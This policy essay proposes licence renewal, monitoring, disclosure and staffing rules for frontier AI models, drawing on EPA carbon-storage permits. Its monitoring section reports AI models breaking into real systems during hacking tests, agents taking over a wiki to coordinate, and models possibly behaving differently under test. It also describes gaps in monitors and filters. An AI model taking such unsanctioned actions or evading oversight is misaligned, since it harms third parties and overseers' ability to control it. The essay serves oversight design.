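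Officials tend to soften a deadline that would cause this much trouble. EPA's 2021 general permit for stormwater from industrial sites expired in early 2026 before the agency had issued a replacement. Sites that already had coverage kept it, but new sites could not get any (J. J. Keller, *EPA temporarily extends 2021 MSGP coverage*). EPA responded on 27 February with a "no action assurance", a statement that it does not intend to enforce a requirement in specified circumstances. An AI authority facing the shutdown of a model with hundreds of millions of users would be under far more pressure to issue something similar, or to approve the renewal after a superficial review.

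Narrowing the licence is a middle option. The model stays available for its existing uses, but the developer faces extra restrictions until the authority decides. Suppose a review is due on 1 March 2028 and the developer has sent its evidence on time, but the authority has not finished. From 1 March, the developer may not connect the model to new kinds of tools or raise the computing power it uses per answer. From 1 June, it must also switch off the functions whose safety evidence goes out of date fastest, such as autonomous hacking tools for security companies. The other functions stay available to ordinary users.

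Narrowing a licence's terms while its renewal is overdue protects less than letting it lapse, because attackers can still find new ways round the model's safeguards. But it limits the growth in what the model can do, and it gives the developer a reason to chase a late decision. The authority would be under less pressure to approve the renewal without proper scrutiny, since its delay would at worst hold back a feature rather than force a shutdown. It would have to agree the narrower terms when it first grants the licence, while it has the evidence in front of it. A developer could also find the restrictions acceptable, in which case the delay might last for years, as it does for expired permits.

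None of the four environmental permits narrows automatically in this way, so the case for automatic narrowing rests on reasoning about incentives, not on evidence from practice. The permit rules do support treating the two kinds of lateness differently, since a discharger keeps the protection of continuance only if it applies in time. An AI law could likewise let the licence lapse if the developer withheld its evidence, and narrow it if the authority was slow. The authority would need to check quickly that the evidence was complete. Otherwise, developers could file a thin report on the last day and blame the authority for the delay.

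The default matters much less for a model with published weights, because a narrowed or lapsed licence would stop new distribution but not the use of copies people had already downloaded.

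## What a licence holder must measure and report after release

A reviewer needs to know how a model has behaved since the last decision, but the developer of a hosted model holds most of that evidence. Environmental permits handle the same problem with a monitoring plan, a written, enforceable list of what the permit holder must measure and report.

A Class VI plan is useful because its measurements can prove the operator's prediction wrong, for example when carbon dioxide reaches a monitoring well years early.

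An AI monitoring plan can easily fail to test the claims on which the licence was granted. Suppose a developer gets a licence partly by claiming that its filter stops nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, and then reports every quarter how many requests the filter stopped. That number can never show that the claim is false, because it leaves out the requests the filter missed. To check the claim, somebody has to send the model disguised requests and record how many get through.

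### The parts of a plan

The table outlines a plan for a frontier model that its developer hosts. The suggested intervals are meant to provide information for a review every six months.

| Part | What it observes | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ability tests | Scores on agreed dangerous tasks, using the latest tools and prompting methods | Every three months, and before any change to the weights | The authority and an outside evaluator |
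| Misuse detection | Users seeking help with attacks, fraud or weapons | Continuously, with monthly totals | The developer; the authority sees totals and serious cases |
| Agent logs | What the model does when it works with little supervision | Continuous recording, with a random sample checked monthly | The developer; the evaluator sees the sample |
| Safeguard tests | How many disguised requests get through, and how much traffic the safeguards cover | Monthly | The authority |
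| Incident reports | Harm, near misses, theft of weights, loss of control | Within days | The authority, then the public in summary |
| Access for outside evaluators | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claims | Before each review and after serious incidents | The evaluator sees everything and reports to the authority |

Repeated ability tests are the closest equivalent to pressure readings, because the developer can forecast a score and compare it with the result. They miss any ability that nobody thought to test, and even good tests become less useful over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

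The authority can learn from misuse detection what attackers are trying to do. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and estimated how far AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of each group's work. But published cases cover only the people the company caught, and a rise in their number could mean more misuse or better detection. A user who spreads a task over several accounts, or takes the harmful step on another company's model, may never look suspicious to anyone. The authority could have testers pose as such users and report what share of them the developer noticed.

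People can learn what an autonomous agent did from its logs, but only if they check the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched that summer for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which they believed a model could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The scan relied on an AI agent and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the search found no other incident of similar severity.

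The wider search is reassuring about those records, but the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. If the developer chooses which logs to search, it will miss problems wherever its assumptions are wrong. A random sample of all the logs avoids this. Even complete logs have a gap when customers run agents on their own machines, because the developer may see the agent's messages but not what its commands did.

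Tests of a safeguard can fail to show that it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months and covered about 400,000 exchanges a day. Monthly attacks on the filter would have missed this if the testers' own requests went through it. The plan therefore also has to measure what share of all traffic passes through each safeguard. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists another case the company disclosed, in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

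Incident reports depend on the developer noticing an incident and choosing to disclose it. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI apparently knew of this many months before the public did, according to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*.

A prompt report may still contain a mistaken explanation. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later revised this explanation. In its September assessment, the company judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted against its intentions. An authority should therefore ask for the underlying record as well as the company's explanation.

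Outside testers sometimes find problems that a developer has not. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a hacking challenge, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. The rate of nine in 43 is therefore not an estimate of how often a model with safeguards would misbehave for ordinary customers, but the runs do show what kind of behaviour the safeguards have to contain.

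### A forecast that can fail

Suppose an authority licenses an agent in March 2027. The developer forecasts that the agent will seriously exceed its instructions, for example by using a password without permission, in no more than two of every 100,000 tasks. Each month an outside evaluator checks a random sample of 50,000 logs. If the forecast is right, the evaluator should find at most about one case a month on average. Under the licence, four or more cases in a month trigger a reassessment.

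The evaluator finds one case in April, none in May and six in June. If the true rate were still two in 100,000, six or more cases would occur in fewer than one month in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation. The authority re-examines the evidence on the agent's behaviour before anyone knows the cause. Customers may have started giving the agent longer tasks, or a new tool may have created more ways for it to go wrong.

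The size of the sample determines whether the measurement could show that the forecast is wrong. If the true rate rose to five times the forecast, an evaluator who checked 10,000 logs a month would find no cases in more than a third of months, and would almost never find the four needed to set off the trigger. With 50,000 logs, the same rise would set off the trigger in about three months out of four. At that sample size, there would be a false alarm in about 2% of months when the forecast is correct.

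Reading 50,000 logs at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, so an AI model would have to do most of the reading. The evaluator can estimate the share of violations the model misses by planting logs that contain known violations. If the model catches 80 of 100 planted cases, the June sample, in which six cases were found, probably contained seven or eight.

Real thresholds are rarely this precise. Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen extensive private data agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If evaluators with that much access can say only that a crossing is plausible, the threshold is not tied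 closely enough to a measurement to work as a trigger.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed, that a model was very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour without the company knowing, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. An appendix described how Anthropic monitored its own use of the models. Some software checked records afterwards, and other measures blocked actions as they happened.

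In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) asked whether the low rating was right. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had supplied other material along with its drafts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October 2025 review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

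Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, contributed less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. By the Class VI standard this is the most damaging criticism, because results that would look much the same whether the risk was low or high cannot contradict the claim that it is low.

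The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A METR researcher had earlier worked inside Anthropic to test the monitoring of agents and found weaknesses, which METR (2026) described in its June progress report.

If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the rating will soon be out of date, since those abilities are growing quickly. A licence based on the same reasoning would need frequent tests, especially of covert abilities. The authority could not assume that monitoring would keep the risk low once the models could cause a catastrophe.

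Anthropic does not appear to have answered the review publicly. But five days before METR published it, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators would use company equipment and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. It also quoted Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

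Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A licence could fix the problem of authority by giving evaluators a legal right of access, but it would not increase their numbers or loosen their ties to the people they assess.

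Outside review can improve a developer's evidence even when the review has no legal force. METR (2026) issued an updated review of the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version of the report to match. Several developers have also been willing to take part in the same exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, though only for one month and only because all four agreed.

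### What the authority could publish

Anthropic's offer of closer access gave METR more evidence but less freedom to publish it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

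Carbon storage operators have made similar claims about much less sensitive information. They must send EPA monitoring results every six months, and EPA opened a public repository for such documents in April 2024. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that by October the repository contained no six-monthly reports for one of the two Decatur wells, and only some for the other. The operator had claimed that the reports were proprietary business information, and a programme manager told the inspectors that EPA could not post any more until it had finished examining the claim.

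Residents near the wells could not easily read the results of tests meant to protect their drinking water. One report that is now public disclosed the failed pressure gauge, which neighbours would want to know about. In a separate lapse in 2023, an EPA regional office said it would make the records behind two permits available at its own office, in a different state from the wells. The inspector general recommended a procedure for making more information public, and EPA has since carried out that recommendation.

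The reports stayed secret because EPA withheld them by default while it considered the operator's confidentiality claim. An AI law could reverse this default by requiring the developer to justify each claim when it files the evidence, and requiring the authority to publish the material after 60 days unless it has upheld the claim.

Some of those claims should succeed. Anthropic says that part of its safety evidence could help malicious actors and that part is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. A published prompt that defeats a biology filter is dangerous, unlike a pressure reading from a well. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone depends on judgements they cannot inspect. Her argument is strongest for the risk of people losing control of AI, because there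 is no settled way to measure that risk and outside researchers need to see the evidence to invent one.

An AI authority could publish a good deal without touching the dangerous parts:

- each forecast behind the licence, and whether it has held;
- the date of each test and the version of the model;
- the share of traffic that each safeguard covered;
- the number of incidents, and how long each went unnoticed;
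- a description of everything withheld, with the reason.

METR's table is a working example of the last item. The authority itself should receive everything unredacted, because a developer could otherwise use confidentiality to keep an unwelcome measurement from the officials who have to act on it.

### Private conversations

Misuse detection and log reviews require software, and sometimes people, to read what users write. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and few would expect a regulator or its contractors to see the conversation.

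In one pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers study its systems without access to raw conversations, and kept the data and computing on its own servers. Anthropic could check the findings for breaches of privacy, information that would help people break its rules, company secrets and errors, but the researchers were free to publish results it disliked. This arrangement suits questions about how people use a model, but it is a weaker check on the developer, because researchers who see only summaries cannot tell what the summarising software left out.

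An authority could reduce the intrusion by having evaluators plant invented conversations, which test the developer's detection without exposing any user. If evaluators need real logs, they could read a small random sample on the developer's premises after software has removed names and other identifying details. Removing names does not always hide who someone is, so access should stay limited.

It is harder to decide how long the developer should keep its logs. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August. If a similar incident had happened in customers' use, under a rule that deletes records after 30 days, there would have been no records left to examine. But keeping every conversation for a year creates a store of private information that thieves and litigants would want. A plan could set a short period for ordinary chats and a longer one for agents that can send messages, spend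 money or run code, since agents can do more damage and their logs contain less private information. Some customers, such as hospitals, may insist that the developer keep nothing, and would then need to keep and check the logs themselves.

### Models with published weights

Nobody can monitor a model's use centrally once its weights are public, because the developer has no logs of what people do with their copies. Cloud companies that run the model for customers could report on their own traffic, but users with suitable hardware can run it themselves.

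Testing, however, becomes easier, because any evaluator can download the model, fine-tune it as an attacker would and publish the findings without asking the developer for access or letting it redact them. The authority could pay for such tests every few months and search public websites for altered versions that do better on dangerous tasks.

Measurements taken after a developer publishes a model's weights can contradict the developer's forecast as clearly as measurements of a hosted model can, but the authority cannot then restrict the copies people already have. The forecast would therefore have to cover the model with its safeguards removed and with any further training an outsider could afford, and evaluators would have to test the model in that state before the developer published the weights.

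## How long reviews take and who does them

Competent staff have to read the evidence that a monitoring plan produces. EPA has been short of such people since companies began applying for Class VI permits in large numbers in 2021. Its Class VI record consists almost entirely of first approvals, but the same staff will also have to carry out the five-year reviews. An AI authority would likewise have to divide its staff between first approvals and reviews.

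### How the queue outgrew the staff

Companies sent EPA only eight Class VI applications in the first ten years of the rule. Between May 2021 and July 2024 they applied for permits for 205 more wells, according to the July 2025 evaluation by the EPA Office of Inspector General. In the busiest year, fiscal 2023, EPA received applications for 116 wells. Congress had made the tax credit for storing carbon dioxide more generous in 2022.

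Congress also gave the programme more money, and EPA increased the number of full-time posts working on Class VI by 147%, from 15.25 in fiscal 2021 to 37.7 in fiscal 2024. Over the same period, the number of pending permits rose by more than 2,800%. With 145 wells waiting in July 2024, that implies about five were waiting in 2021, so EPA went from about three posts per waiting well to about one for every four.

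Most of the extra posts came from other work. The whole injection well programme, which covers five other classes of well, grew only from 69.35 posts to 73.28, and the number left for those five classes fell by a third, from about 54 to 36. An AI authority could likewise handle a surge of new models by reassigning the staff who re-examine old ones.

EPA was also slow to build its own expertise with the extra money. By May 2024 it had used about $10.5 million of a special fund for Class VI permitting, 85% of it on outside help. It also missed the deadline for spending $1.2 million that Congress had intended for training regulators. It put that money towards office costs and later set aside the same amount from the next year's budget.

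### Whose delay it was

EPA aimed to decide each application within 24 months of declaring it complete. In February 2026, its public *UIC Class VI Permit Tracker* listed expected times of about 18 months for technical review, 60 days for drafting the permit, 30 to 45 days for public comment and 90 days for the final decision. The steps after technical review would therefore take about six months, so an AI authority that copied them would need half a year per model even if its tests took no time.

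In December 2023, EPA expected to decide 36 applications during 2024 and to miss its timeliness goal on 24 of them, by an average of 212 days. By January 2025, it had decided six of those 24. The Chicago office missed the goal by six days on two of them, and the San Francisco office missed it by nearly 13 months on the other four.

It is hard to say who was responsible for those 13 months. EPA sent the San Francisco applicants eight requests for more information and waited a total of 402 days for the replies, which accounts for the whole delay if the waits did not overlap. EPA normally allows 30 days for a reply, so eight replies at that pace would still have taken 240 days. Slow replies explain the other 162 days. The 240 days came from the number of requests, for which either side could be to blame. An applicant that submits a weak computer model causes more questions, and a reviewer who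 asks them in batches adds another wait with each batch.

By January 2025 EPA had sent applicants 93 requests about the 163 wells then under review. Applicants took 51 days on average to answer, and the slowest reply took 278 days. Practice varied widely between offices. Chicago sent 43 requests about 29 wells and received replies in 39 days on average, while San Francisco sent 29 requests about 53 wells and received replies in 65 days on average. A staff member in Dallas said that office might put 60 to 100 comments into a single request.

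The first check, for completeness, was more clearly EPA's responsibility. The agency's rules allow 30 days, but 40% of the checks on applications under review in May 2024 had taken longer. In December 2023 headquarters had told regional offices to use contractors for all of these checks. Two months later, four of the six offices with experience of the work were using no contractors, and the other two used them only for some applications.

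The Chicago, Dallas and San Francisco offices held 122 of the 145 pending applications in July 2024, and all three said they lacked the computer modelling expertise needed to check an area of review. One regional manager suggested that a goal of 24 to 36 months, depending on the project, would be more realistic.

EPA objected that the inspector general had treated the 24-month goal as firmer than it was. It said the time depends on the quality of the application. EPA agreed to assess the causes of delay, then listed seven measures it had already taken, including a "Tiger Team" of senior officials. When the inspector general asked for any assessment the team had made, EPA supplied nothing new. None of the seven measures addressed the time applicants take to reply, and the inspector general left the recommendation open.

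By April 2026 EPA had removed the 24-month goal from the tracker. The agency now promises decisions "as expeditiously as possible" and sets a "custom goal" for each project, under a priority system that began on 20 April. Separate goals may be more realistic, since a site full of old oil wells takes longer to check than one that nobody has drilled. But outsiders can no longer count late permits against a single standard, and EPA can change the deadlines it sets for itself.

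An AI law could set the review deadline and pause it while the developer answers questions. EPA's tracker already records how many days the agency spends waiting for each applicant. An AI authority would need the same kind of record if a licence lapsed when the developer was late but was only narrowed when the authority was late.

### Who checks the computer models

EPA used contractors or national laboratories to check the computer model behind every application that reached technical review. The national laboratories are research centres that belong to the Department of Energy, and private organisations run nearly all of them. EPA signed two agreements with the department worth about $8 million, with an option to spend a further $23 million.

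The inspector general questioned the whole $8 million. Federal purchasing rules let EPA use these laboratories only for work that private companies cannot do, and EPA had not checked whether one could do this work. A private contractor had reviewed the models for two earlier permits. EPA defended its choice by citing the laboratories' "unique expertise".

EPA also struggled to supervise the work it was paying for. The laboratories did not send about 20% of their monthly progress reports between July 2022 and April 2024. One laboratory sent no reports for 17 months but billed EPA for about $112,000. Another billed nearly $108,000 for a five-month period in which it reported costs of about $75,000, with one report missing. The inspector general gave no opinion on whether the bills were accurate, and criticized EPA's supervision more than the laboratories' science.

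Outside experts helped EPA start reviews it could not have done alone, but an office without modellers can't easily tell whether a contractor's review is good. EPA has since begun to build its own modelling skills through workshops, an internal group of modellers and a liaison at five of the laboratories. An AI authority would need some technical experts of its own from the start, because it would have to judge a developer's tests and an outside evaluator's criticism of them.

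### Counting the queue

*Carbon Capture Is Booming* (Hofmann, 2026) reported that by September 2026 EPA had issued 19 Class VI permits and was reviewing another 142 applications, a third of them less than a year old. Other published figures differ widely, mainly because sources count different things. EPA requires a separate application and permit for each well but groups wells by project on its website, and market analysts often call a whole project one application. Braun (2025) counted 70 applications at EPA in December 2025. *Class VI approvals build, submissions slow* (Haubert, 2026) counted 106 across all regulators in March 2026, covering 387 wells.

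| Date | Source | Wells at EPA | Projects at EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EPA Office of Inspector General | 145 | – |
| January 2025 | EPA Office of Inspector General | 163 | – |
| December 2025 | Braun | – | 70, of which 18 were moving to Texas |
| February 2026 | EPA | – | 52 |
| End of March 2026 | Haubert | 211 | 54 |
| April 2026 | EPA | – | 32 |
| September 2026 | Hofmann | 142 | – |

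The project counts agree well up to March. Subtracting the 18 Texas projects from Braun's 70 leaves 52, the number on EPA's February chart. The April chart omits 22 of these projects and adds two. Some of the 22 had left the queue, including the Marquis project in Illinois, which had received its permit. But the Pine Hills project in Alabama is also missing, although its developer was still pursuing it in September, so the April chart probably doesn't cover the whole queue.

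The well counts, 211 and 142, are harder to reconcile. Haubert's figure of 211 may include wells that companies had planned but not yet applied for. Companies withdrew four applications in the first quarter of 2026, but these covered only nine wells, too few to explain the difference.

Decisions are coming slowly. Haubert counted three approvals in 2025 and three more by 10 April 2026. At the 2025 rate, regulators would need about 35 years to clear the 106 projects that were waiting in March. They will probably move faster, since EPA indicated that nearly two dozen more applications could reach the draft stage in 2026. But Haubert noted that extensions "remain common".

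### Handing permits to the states

The main remedy on offer is primacy, in which EPA gives a state authority over Class VI permits. By May 2026 six states had it: Arizona, Louisiana, North Dakota, Texas, West Virginia and Wyoming. Each state's rules must be at least as strict as the federal ones, and EPA still oversees the state programs.

The early results were encouraging. North Dakota approved one permit in four months and took about nine on average, according to JD Supra's *The State of CCS Permitting Generally*, a 2024 legal commentary. E&E News reported that the state approved the ethanol producer Red Trail Energy's project in less than five months, after the company had waited years for EPA. Wyoming's first three permits took ten months, according to *Wyoming Issues First Batch of Class VI Permits* from ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies. JD Supra puts the time at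 a little over a year.

These states had few applications. E&E News' *States jockey for carbon storage authority from Trump EPA* reported that North Dakota had approved eight permits since 2018 and that all eight wells were operating. Wyoming had issued nine, but only one of those wells was under construction, so a quick permit does not mean that a company is ready to use it.

#### Louisiana

Louisiana inherited a long queue of applications, covering 55 wells, when EPA gave it primacy at the start of 2024. By May 2026 the state's list had grown to 33 projects with 105 wells, according to the Louisiana Department of Conservation and Energy's *Class VI Permits and Applications*. The state had approved one project and denied another, and companies had withdrawn four. It had not started a technical review of 17 of the remaining 27. One of those 17, the Minerva project, had been waiting since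 its developer applied to EPA in January 2022.

The approved project, Hackberry, spent 29 months at EPA and another 19 with the state. EPA had declared the application complete in November 2021, and Louisiana checked it for completeness again in March 2024. A second project received its permits in June 2026 (Oil & Gas Journal, *Strategic Biofuels gains key permitting for Louisiana clean energy project*), more than three years after its developer first applied to EPA.

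Each carbon capture project in Louisiana needs about 2,000 hours of review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Landry orders moratorium on new carbon capture projects, industry pushes back*. At that rate, the 33 projects would need about 66,000 hours, or nearly 32 people working full time for a year. Governor Jeff Landry paused new applications on 15 October 2025. The department confirms in *CO2 Capture and Storage Limits and Moratorium* that the pause left existing applications in place and was meant to ease the load from applications that arrived in the first year of primacy, the state's authority to issue the permits itself. The order also told officials to prioritise projects based on factors such as completeness, filing date, industrial demand and complexity. Braun reported that the state was concentrating on five projects, and that investors worried because the pause had no end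 date.

#### Texas

In November 2025, Texas received primacy over Class VI wells, which gave its oil and gas regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas, primary authority over wells that store carbon dioxide underground. In *Texas Granted Primacy Over Class VI Wells* (2025), the commission promised to "streamline the application process". It expected to review applications in six months, with another six before injection could begin.

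ExxonMobil's Rose carbon storage project, near Beaumont, is an awkward early case of a change in regulator. EPA had issued final permits for its three wells by early December, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *ExxonMobil advances Rose carbon storage project in Texas with Class VI permits* (2025). A community association challenged them before EPA's appeals board. In January, ExxonMobil (2026) asked the board to dismiss the case because Texas now issued the permits and was running its own process. The company also opposed moving the case to a state tribunal, arguing that the rules did not provide for it. If ExxonMobil succeeds, residents will lose their federal challenge because the regulator changed.

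Enerdata's *ExxonMobil secures permits for 53 MtCO2 Rose CCS project in Texas (US)* (2026) reports that the commission approved the three permits by two votes to one in September. Texas had taken over ten months earlier, and federal staff had already reviewed the project.

#### Safety and liability

Foxhall (2026) reports in *As Texas embraces carbon storage, a Black community questions the risks* that East Texas residents near the wells fear for their safety as the Rose project prepares to start. Palacios, a critic, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that the state regulator "handles bad actor companies with kid gloves", and pointed to existing injection wells that had sent water bursting to the surface. Supporters replied that the regulator had regulated deep injection wells since 1982 and employed trained staff, and EPA (2025) agreed that the state was ready. In Alabama, which does not have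 primacy, Hofmann found a county commission unanimously opposed to the Pine Hills project and a resident who felt that nobody was listening.

States also differ on how long an operator stays responsible after it stops injecting. According to JD Supra, the minimum is ten years in North Dakota, 20 in Wyoming and 50 in Louisiana, which raised its minimum from ten after EPA expressed concern. North Dakota is therefore the quickest state both to approve a well and to take over responsibility for it. That could leave taxpayers paying for a late leak, although nothing suggests that the early handover is why North Dakota approves permits faster. Wells in states with primacy are also harder for outsiders to track, because EPA's public repository of Class VI documents leaves them out.

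The same remedy would work badly for AI. A well sits in one state, but a developer releases a model in all of them at once, so state licensing would produce up to 50 reviews of the same model. National governments could share the work instead, for instance if the US accepted British test results. Any such arrangement should carry over evidence, deadlines and appeals when a case changes hands, so that no applicant has to start again as Hackberry did.

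### The public bodies that test AI models

The public bodies that already test frontier models are the best guide to a licensing authority's capacity. Of these, CAISI has had the smallest budget. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

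The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tested more than 30 models between its founding in November 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 15 a year. The EU's AI Office began with about €46.5 million and had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officials, and the office also has to promote European AI. These figures are at least a year old, and budgets and staffing may have grown since.

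Testers usually get a few weeks with a model. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and the June 2026 executive order gives the US government up to 30 days. Those periods reflect the developer's launch date, so they are weak evidence of how long a thorough review would take. A tester who runs out of time can publish what it has found so far, but a licensing authority would have to make a decision, give its reasons and be ready to defend them in court.

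### How many people an AI authority would need

The number of reviews depends on how many models are in use, while the number of approvals depends on how many are new. If developers release 12 new models a year and each stays in use for two and a half years, there will be 30 licensed models at any time. Reviewing each one every quarter means 12 approvals and 120 reviews a year. Triggers add more, so the yearly workload is:

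hours = (new models × hours per approval) + (licensed models × reviews per year × hours per review) + (licensed models × triggered reassessments per year × hours per reassessment)

Nobody has measured these hours for frontier models, but Louisiana's 2,000 hours per storage project can serve as an estimate for an approval. If a scheduled review takes 500 hours, and each model has two triggered reviews a year that take 200 hours each, the yearly total is 96,000 hours, with 24,000 for approvals, 60,000 for scheduled reviews and 12,000 for triggered reviews. A reviewer paid for 2,080 hours a year might spend 1,600 of them on reviews, after holidays, training and meetings, so the authority would need 60 reviewers.

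| Case | Approvals | Scheduled reviews | Hours a year | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 models, reviewed quarterly | 12 | 120 | 96,000 | 60 |
| 30 models, reviewed every six months | 12 | 60 | 66,000 | 41 |
| 60 models, reviewed quarterly, because each stays in use for five years | 12 | 240 | 168,000 | 105 |
| 30 models, reviewed quarterly, with each review as thorough as an approval | 12 | 120 | 276,000 | 173 |

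The authority's workload depends most on how thorough each review is. If it repeats the full approval every quarter, it needs nearly three times as many people, so it should reuse old evidence wherever nothing relevant has changed. The workload also depends on how long developers keep old models available, and the authority could reduce it by encouraging them to retire models that few people use.

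A staffing shortfall would mostly affect scheduled reviews. An authority with 50 reviewers would have 80,000 hours a year for 96,000 hours of work. If it finished approvals and triggered reassessments first, it would miss 32 scheduled reviews in the first year, and the backlog would grow by another 32 each year.

Even 60 reviewers would struggle in a busy month. They have 8,000 hours a month, just enough for one approval, ten scheduled reviews and five triggered reassessments. If three developers apply in the same month, as they may when racing each other, the work rises to 12,000 hours. Officials would probably put off the reviews, as Oregon officials did with permit renewals. The authority could prevent this by giving the reviews their own team and budget, which managers could not use for approvals.

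Employing sixty reviewers is possible, since the UK institute has more technical staff than that, though they also do research. Hiring them quickly would be harder. EPA took three years to add 22 Class VI posts, partly by moving people from other work, and it was not competing with AI companies for staff.

### Who would pay

Sixty people at $250,000 each would cost $15 million a year. If computing and outside tests cost as much again, the total would be $30 million, or $1 million for each of 30 licensed models. That fee would hardly affect a developer that spends billions of dollars a year on AI. A small company or a university that publishes a model's weights would find it harder to pay, so the fee should rise with revenue.

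What the law allows fees to be spent on matters more than the amount. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing new medicines, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. Until 2002, the FDA could not use the money to monitor the safety of medicines already on the market. An AI authority that charged only for approvals would also favour approvals over later reviews. A yearly fee for each licensed model would pay for those reviews and give developers a reason to retire old models.

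Fees also make an authority dependent on the companies it regulates. It would be safer for the law to set the amount and require the developer to pay it whether the authority approves or refuses the model. The fee should rise automatically with costs, which Oregon's air permit fees do not.

### Private assessors

An authority could also leave much of the work to private assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would. If they did 80% of the hours on scheduled reviews, the authority's own work would fall from 96,000 hours to 48,000. It would still have to repeat some of their reviews to check quality. Repeating one in ten would add 6,000 hours, for a total of 54,000, so the authority would need about 34 reviewers instead of 60.

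The main conflict of interest is that the developer chooses and pays its assessor. Even if the payment cannot depend on the result, an assessor can expect to lose the next contract if its report is strict. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of revoking the licence of an assessor that approves an unsafe model works only if someone discovers the mistake, which may not happen until there is an accident.

The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has tested a better arrangement. Factories there used to hire the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with the regulator and 473 factories. For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements.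 Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

An AI authority could copy all of this by choosing the assessors itself and paying them from the yearly fees. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and each one needs time to learn a developer's systems. Judging whether a model is safe is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so two honest assessors could disagree.

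Public laboratories have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply its models to the US national laboratories, so a laboratory that assessed an OpenAI model would be judging one of its suppliers. METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, but it still has social ties to their staff and depends on them for access. The authority could require assessors to declare such ties and bar them from working for a developer for a year after assessing it.

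These rules would shrink an already small pool of assessors. With only two or three capable organisations, the authority would find it hard to bar one that did poor work.

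## Enforcement, and the leak at Decatur

A review that finds a problem changes nothing unless the authority acts on it. For Class VI permits, the evidence on whether the authority acts comes from ADM's site at Decatur, where carbon dioxide and brine escaped from the storage rock for nearly two years through a well that ADM had drilled to monitor for leaks.

### How a monitoring well became the leak

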